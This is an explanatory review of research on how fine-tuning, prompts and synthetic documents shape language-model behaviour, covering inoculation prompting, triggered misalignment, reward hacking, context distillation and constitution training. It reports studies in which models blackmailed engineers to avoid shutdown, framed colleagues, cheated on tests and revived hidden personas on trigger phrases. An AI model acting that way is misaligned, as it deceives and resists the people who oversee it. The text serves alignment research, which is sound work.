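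Prompting and fine-tuning may change a model differently even when they lead to similar answers. After Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad advice, its representation of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards true on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In a broader test, the model maintained 56% of the false claims when challenged. By contrast, prompts with up to 32 biographical facts made the same model adopt historical personas but hardly changed what it represented as true. Those prompts didn't contain examples of harmful advice, so they don't show whether Liu and colleagues' demonstrations change what a model represents as true or only how it behaves while they remain in the prompt.

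## Instructions added during training and removed afterwards

An instruction can have nearly opposite effects in a prompt and in training data. A model told in its prompt to be malicious will often behave maliciously. But if developers put the same instruction before harmful training examples and leave it out after training, the model usually behaves better than if they had trained it on the examples alone. This technique is called inoculation prompting. It can greatly change what a model learns with a single sentence, whereas most warnings and disclaimers in training data have had little effect.

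### Capitals without Spanish

Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits and applies them to unrelated requests. Suppose a developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Inoculation prompting then takes four steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
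2. Put it in the system prompt of every training example, and leave the questions and answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

With invented sentences, the training data and the hoped-for result look like this:

| | System prompt | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | You always speak in Spanish. | Ana has four apples and buys two. How many does she have? | ANA TIENE SEIS MANZANAS. |
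| Use | none | What is the capital of France? | THE CAPITAL OF FRANCE IS PARIS. |

After this training, GPT-4.1 almost never answered ordinary chat requests in Spanish, but still often used capitals. Training with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses" instead had the reverse effect. However, GPT-4.1 learned the capitals less well when Tan and colleagues inoculated it against Spanish. A small Qwen model didn't have this problem.

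The proposed mechanism is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn, as a predictive label does in the two-weight model. Suppose that before training the model has a 1% chance of responding in Spanish and, independently, a 1% chance of responding in capitals. Spanish and capitals then each add 4.6 nats to the loss. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 98%, Spanish adds only 0.02 nats, while capitals still add 4.6. Gradient descent then pushes the model strongly toward capitals and only weakly toward Spanish.

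The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on answers that cheat at their task, and on odd tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made the models broadly misaligned, even the last, which contains nothing harmful. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in each case. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it without the instruction.

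### The instruction has to fit the trait

An instruction doesn't work just because it resembles one that does. In training on insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared an instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors with a similarly worded placebo saying only that users often ask for code. Only the first greatly reduced misalignment. Single words also mattered, since instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that only mentioned being evil.

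In another experiment, Tan and colleagues found that the effect depends on what the instruction means to the particular model. They first trained a model to speak Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Including "You are Bob" during this second round of training reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, but it had no such effect on a model without the earlier training. "You are Alice" was less effective at reducing capitals, for reasons that remain unclear.

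A developer can inoculate a model against a trigger without knowing what the trigger is. In a dataset of 12,000 programs, half were insecure, and the requests for those contained a special string. A model trained on this data became misaligned whenever the string appeared. Training with an instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contains "an unusual token" largely prevented this. A plain instruction to be malicious was much less effective.

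Wichers and colleagues, in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the instructions that best bring out a trait before training also protect best against it. They used four kinds of training data:

| Training data | Unwanted trait | Correlation between bringing out the trait and preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the test shown | Writing code for that test alone | 0.57 |
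| Restaurant reviews with sentiment scores | Scoring reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths problems that the user has solved correctly | Agreeing with wrong solutions | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but insulting replies from Reddit | Insulting people | 0.69 |

The instructions reduced the unwanted trait in all four settings, mostly with little loss of the wanted skill. In the first setting, every program in the training data was a cheat, but two of four instructions still produced a model that wrote more correct programs than it had before training. On the maths problems, however, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The correlations include neutral and unrelated instructions, so they partly reflect whether an instruction was relevant rather than fine differences among relevant ones.

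The figure for programs comes from Mixtral, a model trained to follow instructions. The pattern didn't hold for a Qwen model without such training, which Wichers and colleagues also used. No instruction made it cheat before fine-tuning, yet several still protected it. An instruction might make cheating more probable but still too rare to appear in a sample of answers. That increase would show in the loss on the training answers, so the loss is probably a better guide for choosing an instruction than the model's behaviour.

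### Less to learn, or a habit tied to the prompt?

A rival explanation is that the instruction acts as a trigger, whether or not the model understands it. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show the trait only after that sentence. Removing the sentence would then hide the trait.

Riché and Warncke tested this idea in seven settings, most of them based on the two original papers. With insecure code, one of their irrelevant prompts significantly reduced emergent misalignment, but with capitalized Spanish, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread further. They also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings, so that the model couldn't tie the trait to one sentence. The wanted trait usually recovered, but the unwanted one often did too, and with insecure code the protection disappeared. Each result came from a single training run,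 so individual comparisons are weak evidence. Riché and Warncke think that inoculation has a real effect of its own, but that studies overstate it when they ignore the change of prompt between training and testing.

The placebo result is one reply to this critique. Another is that random and neutral sentences gave almost no protection in the experiments by Grant and colleagues, so an association with whatever sentence was added can't explain most of the protection. But some irrelevant instructions did help. When the instructions added to malicious training data asked for flattery, the models scored between 12 and 84 out of 100 for malice, depending on the wording, compared with about 92 without any instruction.

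Grant and colleagues also found signs that the critique is partly right. When they tested inoculated models with a different system prompt from the one in training, most of the remaining malice disappeared. On a dataset of flattering answers, a single fixed instruction reduced the flattery score from 94 to about 6, but drawing at random from three instructions reduced it only to 41. If inoculation worked only by leaving the model less to learn, three instructions that each bring out the trait should work about as well as one. A fixed instruction probably also helps by giving the model an easy cue to learn.

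*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why some irrelevant prompts protect a model while others do nothing. It proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context. In this model, training under a prompt that leaves the default persona in place changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character mostly changes that character.

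To test this, they trained 120 models using 15 system prompts, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins) and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal vectors from their values under the default prompt. The further the vectors moved, the more the new behaviour was confined to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model.

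Zhao and colleagues also reduced the distance directly, by training a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. They then taught it to cheat on programming tasks under the same prompt. Without the first round of training, cheating would have been 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. With it, the difference was practically zero. This is stronger evidence than the correlation. An effect of distance would also explain why "You are a malicious, evil assistant" confines misbehaviour well and a bland sentence doesn't, although they didn't test that comparison.

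The two explanations are therefore compatible. An instruction that brings out the trait already does so before training. An unrelated sentence can come to have the same effect, but the model has to learn the connection during training. In both cases, the model may still be able to show the trait.

### Behaviour that comes back

Inoculated models often misbehave again when the prompt resembles the one used in training, and sometimes when it has the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated during training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect in GPT-4.1 with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts caused no misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

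The effect was more extreme with the Hitler facts. A model fine-tuned on these facts without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in the distinctive format from training. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time when that instruction was in the prompt, and almost never when it was absent. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some of the models. An inoculation instruction that mentioned a well-known person from the 20th century left far fewer of these triggers, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona.

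The wording of a prompt doesn't fully predict whether it will restore a behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen models while training them on five kinds of harmful advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation instruction. They then tried many other prompts and recorded the model's internal vectors just before it answered. The more these vectors resembled those from training, the more misaligned the answers were (rank correlation 0.89). Similarity in the meaning of the text correlated less strongly with misalignment (0.67).

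The difference was larger for models inoculated against capitals. There the internal measure had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for text similarity was slightly negative. This is perhaps because a prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like one that asks for them. These correlations don't show that internal similarity causes the behaviour to return. A developer could still use the internal measure to choose which prompts to test, at least among those somebody has thought of.

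Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned once the instruction was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself while following the instruction, the figure was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment. The theory of having less to learn would predict this, because a model assigns higher probability to its own answers. But Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from training on its own answers in a similar test.

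Including written reasoning in the training answers also seemed to help. With the instruction restored, misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. It fell to 6.3% when the answers contained only empty reasoning tags, so the format may explain much of the improvement.

### Permission to cheat

The experiments so far trained models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Models sometimes learn to get the reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Like training on insecure code, this can lead to broader misbehaviour.

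Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied whether permission to cheat prevents this. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to get around them, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In some runs, the system prompt also included theَ statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the models without this permission, in simulated conversations and in two scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

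Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, with combined scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, so the permission prevented the wider effects even though the models still cheated. This may not hold everywhere, since Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

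Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same framing before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not seen the documents. The same framing had worked when it was in the prompt during training.

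Their explanation is that pretraining has already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents were too weak to break this link and may even have strengthened it. But documents could create a new link. When Jose and Stastny trained a model on texts saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made it reason more that way.

This result also counts against the simplest version of the proposed mechanism. The documents made cheating more likely from the start, and the model learned it sooner, yet the misbehaviour spread further. Making a behaviour less surprising is apparently not enough to limit that spread. It may also matter that the expectation comes from an instruction the developer can later remove.

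Permission works less well if the aim is to stop the cheating itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted a test function written by the model. They tested it under four prompts that didn't invite cheating:

| Training | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 37–43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
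| With an instruction to cheat | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| With a penalty for changing the default behaviour | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

An instruction to cheat makes cheating more common during training, so the model makes fewer honest attempts that could earn a reward. This probably explains why its programs hardly improved. The problem doesn't arise when a model trains on fixed answers, because the instruction can't change them.

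The penalty in the last row follows from Zhao and colleagues' theory about the default persona. Leaving out some details, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)$$

averaged over requests $x$. The second term measures how far the model's answers under the default prompt $s_0$ have moved from those of the original model, and $w$ determines how much this counts. The model remains free to change under the training prompt. A more common penalty, which applies to the training prompt instead, also stopped the cheating but prevented most of the improvement in correct solutions. These results come from one small model and one kind of cheating, but they suggest that protecting the default behaviour directly can work better than asking for the unwanted behaviour.

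### Keeping the wanted trait

Inoculation can also weaken traits the developer wants, as it did with the capitals. If every training example contains the instruction, the model never sees the wanted trait without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) address this with a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. They put these under varied prompts, some neutral, some unrelated and some that forbid the unwanted trait. All other examples keep the inoculation instruction.

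Clean examples were only 5% of the data, but they were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training. The experiments covered six pairs of traits, such as speaking French without using capitals. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples helped even when every example carried the inoculation instruction, but varying the clean examples' prompts helped more. The clean examples seem to play the same role as the truthful unlabeled documents in the two-weight model.

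Mistaking a bad example for a clean one does more harm than the reverse. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some clean answers with ones that showed the unwanted trait, the trait spread much more. Adding the inoculation instruction to clean answers did little damage. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.

### Traits that no prompt brings out

Some traits are out of reach for any instruction. A model may refuse to write hate speech, or lack the skill in question. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a low-rank adapter, the small set of extra weights often used for fine-tuning:

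1. Train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it and leave it attached while training a second adapter on the real data.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by seven places in the alphabet, the second by eight and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The model was supposed to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. No instruction could make the original model write in this cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning to do so. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training contained no unencoded French. The adapters also worked against hate speech and in a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions.

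On average over nine settings, the three versions of the method balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than inoculation prompting did. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The simplest version also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. The version that kept the most of the wanted trait left considerably more triggers than the simplest one, so developers still have to choose between keeping the wanted trait and leaving few triggers.

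### Requests and prohibitions

Inoculation prompting seems to conflict with the finding that warnings on insecure code made little difference. This is again partly because the studies used different tests. Enkhbayar measured only whether models wrote insecure code, and Tan and colleagues' inoculated models also kept writing it.

But Wichers and colleagues did reduce the narrow behaviour, by asking for exactly that behaviour during training. The remaining difference may be how the framing relates to the text that follows it. After "Write a program that works only for this test", a cheating program is the right response, so the model can predict it by following instructions, as it already does. When a cheating program follows "Never write a program that works only for this test", it is an example of disobedience, and to predict it the model has to become more likely to cheat or less likely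 to obey. Under the two-weight model, a prohibition that the training answers break should therefore be worse than no instruction at all.

A warning such as "INSECURE, DO NOT USE" falls somewhere in between. It signals that insecure code will follow, which makes the code less surprising, but it gives an assistant no reason to write insecure code.

Several results support this reading. Grant and colleagues found that instructions asking for malice reduced the loss on malicious answers, while neutral instructions slightly increased it. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, notices that a story was false mostly failed to stop the model from believing it, but an instruction to pretend that the story was true prevented the belief when used in chats. The Dymkiewicz experiment with misplaced answers comes closest to testing a prohibition. It put answers with the unwanted trait under prompts that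 didn't ask for it, including some that forbade it, and the trait spread further. However, the experiment mixed prohibitions with neutral and unrelated prompts, and it also removed some of the clean examples, which could have caused the increase even without the prohibitions.

The contrast also can't explain every failure. For example, it can't explain why a notice failed when Slocum and colleagues used it to summarize the false story in advance. It may matter that a request tells the model what to do, whereas a notice only describes a text.

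A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on identical insecure programs, each with a different framing: a request for insecure code, a warning, a prohibition or none. The experimenter would measure the loss on the programs under each framing before training, then test each trained copy without the framing for insecure code and broader misalignment. If predictability explains the effect, misalignment should rise with initial loss, and be lowest after the request and highest after the prohibition. If the warning left as little misalignment as the request despite a much higher initial loss, another explanation would be needed.

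## Rules in the system prompt and rules taught by training

An inoculation instruction helps only because the developer later removes it. Most of the rules that developers write should instead hold in every conversation. Take the rule "Say when you are unsure". There are at least four ways to give it to a model:

| Route | What the model trains on | Rule in the prompt during use? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing new | Yes |
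| Examples | Answers such as "I'm not certain, but she may have been born in 1871" | No |
| Documents | Articles on why an assistant should admit doubt | No |
| Context distillation | The answers the model gives when the rule is in its prompt | No |

### A rule the model reads every time

A rule in the system prompt is easier to change than one taught by training. If the model hedges too much, the developer edits one sentence and the next conversation uses the new version. The developer can also easily measure the rule's effect by asking the model the same questions with and without it.

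But the rule's authority depends on earlier training. A model without instruction tuning treats "Say when you are unsure" as text to continue, and many kinds of text could follow it. The model also has to learn whose instructions take priority. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave, ranks Anthropic above operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and operators above users. A system prompt usually comes from the operator, so it can override a user's message only if the model has learned something like this ranking.

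Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the system prompt, and the rule with it. A long prompt may also weaken the rule, because attention shares sum to 1 and added text can reduce the rule's share. Lampinen and colleagues found that longer prompts made Gemini's answers worse, although their prompts contained facts rather than rules. Later text can also override the rule. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, hidden instructions often made Gemini misbehave, although a system message labelling the text as untrusted prevented this.

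*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction tuning at first made models rely more on their prompts when these contradicted what the models had already learned, but that this reliance fell as training continued. The pattern appeared in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with several widely used instruction datasets.

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to the training data. According to the summary in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), many examples have answers that the model already knows, and training on these strengthens its reliance on memory. If a passage states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the question asks where the tower is, the model can predict "Paris" from the passage or from memory, so the example doesn't teach it to prefer the passage. It would learn that preference only from examples where the passage contradicts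 its memory.

Few training examples seem to depend on the prompt at all. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that such examples were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined. Marking them with an indicator during fine-tuning improved the models' performance on tasks that require using the context. The indicator is another label in training data that works, probably because it helps the model predict how the answer relates to the text before it.

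These results are about facts, so they apply directly to a system prompt that gives a new refund period when the model learned the old one in training. They are weaker evidence about a rule of conduct such as "Say when you are unsure", which doesn't contradict any fact the model learned.

### Copying the effect of a prompt into the weights

Context distillation takes a prompt that works and trains its effect into the model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) traces the method to Askell and colleagues, who used it in 2021 with a fixed text about how a model should behave. Snell and colleagues extended it in 2022 to varying prompts and to the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

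Call the model with the rule in its prompt the teacher and the model without it the student. Let $c$ be the rule, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer that the student writes. In the simplest case, the teacher is the original model with weights $\theta_0$. The loss, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives it in slightly different notation, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

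The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum p\log(p/q)$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, are the same, and grows as they differ more. The formula averages this divergence over every token of an answer and over many questions and answers, with $c$ appearing only on the teacher's side.

To see what this teaches, suppose that an answer begins with either a hedge or a plain statement. With invented probabilities, the divergence at that point would be:

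| Question | Hedge without the rule | Hedge with the rule | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was this little-known painter born? | 10% | 80% | 1.15 nats |
| What is the capital of France? | 2% | 3% | 0.002 nats |

Training would push the student strongly towards hedging about the painter and leave its answer about France almost unchanged. The rule doesn't mention painters or capitals, but the teacher applied it where it was unsure, and the loss trains the student's weights to reproduce that behaviour. Training on the sentence "Say when you are unsure" would only make that sentence more probable. Examples written by a person would hedge where the writer was unsure, which may not be where the model is.

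The same reasoning applies to the cake document. If the teacher's prompt contains both the notice and the claim, a teacher that takes the notice into account will answer "350 °F". The student then learns 350, whereas ordinary training on the document makes "450" more probable. In principle, context distillation can therefore preserve the effect of a label that ordinary training would mostly lose, as can training on inferences drawn in the prompt. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, such as missing a "not" or hedging about everything.

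If the teacher writes the answers used in training, the student isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that the student may then perform badly after a partial answer that the teacher would rarely have produced. For example, the student might begin "She was born in 1871", while the teacher nearly always begins with a hedge. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student instead writes the answer without the prompt, and the teacher supplies the probabilities at each token. After "She was born in 1871", the teacher might give a high probability to "though I'm not certain", and the student can learn to add that hedge.

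The student also has to train without the prompt. *P^2O* (2026) describes a version of a reasoning method that left a helpful prompt in the training input. The model came to depend on the prompt and did worse when given only the question. The two-weight model would predict this if the prompt absorbs much of the change.

Some methods keep the instruction in the training input. In *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025) train models on medical and financial texts preceded by study advice, such as an instruction to analyze the next text critically and look for its assumptions. They report that models learned the material better than with ordinary training. But the loss covers only the text, so the model has to predict the same words with or without the advice. If the text contains a false sentence, the model still trains to produce it, even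 when the advice is to read critically. Context distillation differs because the prompt changes the answers that the model learns to give.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to written reasoning. A model with safety rules in its prompt reasons about how they apply to a request and then answers. Training uses the reasoning and the answer but leaves the rules out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

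### Examples that show the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues), published by Anthropic in May 2026, compares several of these routes on a harder problem than admitting doubt. Some of Anthropic's models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In the paper's tests, Claude acts as an agent with tools and has an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time on average.

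They mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When that training didn't cover a scenario, the model seems to have fallen back on expectations from pretraining and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. In one test, for instance, it misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the opportunity to misbehave, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using an extra system prompt with instructions to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. As in context distillation, they removed this prompt before training, but they trained the model on the teacher's written responses instead of the teacher's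 full probabilities. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Both datasets contained only good behaviour, so the difference must come from how the responses presented it. Claude discussed its ethical reasons more often with the extra prompt, while without it Claude often carried on with the task and ignored the chance to misbehave. A comparison using 8,000 transcripts from each dataset gave similar results, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference.

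In another variant, the training data paired highly aligned responses with a prompt instructing the model to stop at nothing in pursuit of its goals. Kutasov and colleagues report that this reduced misbehaviour further. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the instruction makes the good response more surprising. The two-weight model would predict this reduction.

### Why training on the test helped less elsewhere

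In the best examples, which are nothing like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One user, who runs cybersecurity for a power grid, asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the decision needs people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the tests about as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

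The advice dataset also gave the best result on a broad automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios had improved test scores without a similar improvement in audits of other situations. Anthropic used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

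A plausible explanation is that a narrow habit is enough to fit the test-like scenarios. A model could learn to be careful when a company's emails reveal a secret and a competing AI threatens its goals. This would help it do well on the test but be of little use elsewhere. Conversations about power grids and copyright disputes don't contain those cues, so whatever a model learns from them has to be more general to affect its score at all. Training on the test also means that a good score no longer indicates how the model behaves in untried situations.

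The quality of the responses mattered more than the choice of dilemmas. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. So the largest gain again came from text that was in the prompt when Claude wrote the responses but absent when the model trained on them.

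For the rule about doubt, this suggests training on answers from varied topics that explain what is uncertain and why it matters. An answer that adds "I'm not sure" to a birth date obeys the rule, but training on it does little to help the model with a question about drug doses.

### Documents about the constitution

Anthropic's current constitution also focuses on reasons. The earlier one concentrated on explicit principles, as Axios noted in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), while the new one relies more on judgment. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes it as an account of the values Claude should have and the reasons for them. The constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*.

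Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such a text from documents alone. They used synthetic document fine-tuning on a model that had only been pretrained, with Claude writing blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution. They then trained the model on ordinary chats. With more than 300 million tokens of documents, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. (The starting rates are higher than Sonnet 4's because these models had much less safety training.)

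Models learned the constitution's contents less well when Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies. The researchers suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents, and that a chat full of unfamiliar claims could teach a model that assistants make things up. Documents had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values, which test behaviour more than knowledge. Documents that resembled web pages or discussed the constitution freely also worked better than documents that only described how Claude or other AIs follow it.

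Stories helped even when they were unrelated to blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them, many about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Unlike a transcript of a character's actions, a story can explain the reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues wrote the stories to show psychological health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism, but they don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

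A model could memorize the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled the constitution better also behaved better in the blackmail test, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. To use a document about Claude, a model has to treat it as a description of itself, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did not fully do this. A system prompt addressed to "you" avoids that problem.

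Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model further training, using reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The three versions that had already learned from constitution documents kept their advantage over the fourth. But this training rewarded the same sort of conduct the documents described, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking made matters worse in that situation.

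### Stories about well-behaved AI before fine-tuning

A model forms expectations about AI from its pretraining data, which includes many stories of machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI to this data. Models trained on documents about misbehaving AI chose the aligned action in about 60% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 75% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

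OpenAI's March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test with mostly negative results. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the fine-tuning that produces an assistant. Researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action, and a third copy had no midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

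On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. In most tests using realistic chats, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. In tests with tools, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

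OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent as a topic, and that this affected the model more than the choices in the stories did. Similarly, models trained on false facts learned the subject of a document but mostly did not learn from a notice about its truth. The comparison is loose because the alignment stories had no labels.

This result is compatible with the findings on the constitution. Blackmail was the only chat test in which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly did better than the misaligned ones, and Kutasov and colleagues' documents also greatly reduced blackmail. A lack of reasons can't explain OpenAI's weak results on the other tests, because its documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative. Differences in later training may explain more. Kutasov and colleagues followed the documents with chats that included some safety data, which could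 have connected the character in the documents to the assistant, while OpenAI deliberately left such data out. The documents also differed in variety, and Anthropic's discussed a whole character instead of single choices. Nobody has separated these explanations by giving the same later training to models trained on each set of documents.

Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis on how far alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey bases this judgment on experience with many attempts, whereas Kutasov and colleagues mainly describe the ones that worked best.

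Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for and in audits with long conversations, and they still worked on larger models. But these methods were selected because they performed best in the search, and each failure was narrow enough to have a public benchmark. A method can reduce deception on a second benchmark without changing the model's wider character. Developers should therefore probably expect a trained rule to generalize only to a limited extent until tests in quite different situations show otherwise.

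Varying the training situations is an easy way to extend that reach. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to their reinforcement learning environments but kept the users' requests the same. Although the tools were of no use for those requests, the model improved slightly faster on the tests in which it acts as an agent.

### Changing a rule after training

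To revise a rule taught by documents, a developer would ideally return to the pretrained model, train it on new documents and repeat all the later training. This is slow and expensive, so developers usually train the finished assistant on the documents directly, which has side effects. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) found that this shortcut makes a model more likely to treat unrelated, nonexistent things as real. After training on documents about behaviours such as promoting itself, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 3% for the original model.

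Their alternative, which they call grafting, trains the pretrained model on the documents and records the change in its weights, $\Delta$. The developer adds that change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + \Delta$$

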